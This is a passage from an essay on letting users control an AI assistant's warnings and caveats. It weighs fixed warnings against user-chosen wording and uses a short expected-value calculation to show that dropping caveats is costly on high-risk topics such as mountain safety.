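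An assistant could avoid much of this by asking what the person wants from now on. It doesn't need to know the person's motives to ask "Shall I keep mentioning dangers you may not know about?", and it can store the instruction without storing a belief. PRISM participants were also much more consistent in their general rules than in their ratings of single answers. The question is worth asking only if the answer could change something important, so it makes sense when someone is planning a winter climb but not when they are baking a cake.

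### Free wording with fixed warnings

A developer could also let people choose the wording but keep a short list of warnings about serious harm that no setting removes. OpenAI describes a similar structure. Constantin reports that most rules in the Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

The hiker who objects to being steered has the best case against this. The fixed warning itself is the problem for that hiker, and hearing it in a Quirky voice doesn't help. People may also stop reading a warning that never changes, as Bo and colleagues expect with fixed disclaimers. A developer could partly address the objection by giving each warning once and letting adults turn off warnings about their own safety after seeing them. Warnings about harm to others could stay, since the hiker can't consent on behalf of skiers below.

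The proposal also assumes that changing a warning's wording doesn't weaken it. "The slope below the crest avalanches after wind" and "some people worry a bit about that slope" both mention the danger, but only the first is likely to stop anyone. A warm model that can make the moon landings sound disputed could also make an avalanche risk sound disputed. The developer would have to require the assistant to mention the danger and also set how strongly it does so, which means users could not control hedging in those sentences.

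### Whether a rough partition is good enough

A defender of the style-values partition can point out that all three alternatives have drawbacks, while the partition is easy to apply and most conversations are harmless. The partition also often gives the right result by luck. For example, the hiker with the small screen and the one who objects to being steered both want the suggestion of a guide removed, so a developer who treats their votes as style preferences will please them both.

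The numbers for the recipe and the ridge give this defence real support. For a user who dislikes caveats, removing one from a low-risk answer saves 1 and loses 0.1, a gain of 0.9. Removing one from an answer about the ridge saves 1 and loses 2, a net loss of 1. If 5 percent of the user's questions are like the one about the ridge, dropping every caveat produces an average gain of

0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.805

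Keeping the caveats only for the risky questions would raise the average to 0.855. Many developers would reasonably decide that the extra 0.05 isn't worth the trouble.

The result changes if the rare harms are severe. With h at 10,000 for the risky questions, each missing caveat costs 200 and saves 1, and the average becomes

0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 199 = −9.095

At that level of harm, dropping every caveat does more harm than good once more than about 1 question in 220 is risky. The developer wouldn't notice this from ordinary ratings, because hundreds of people would be pleased with a shorter answer for every one who needed a missing caveat.

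The defence is therefore strong for formatting and for caveats on low-risk subjects, but weak for medicine, mountain safety and any other subject where a single omission can kill someone.
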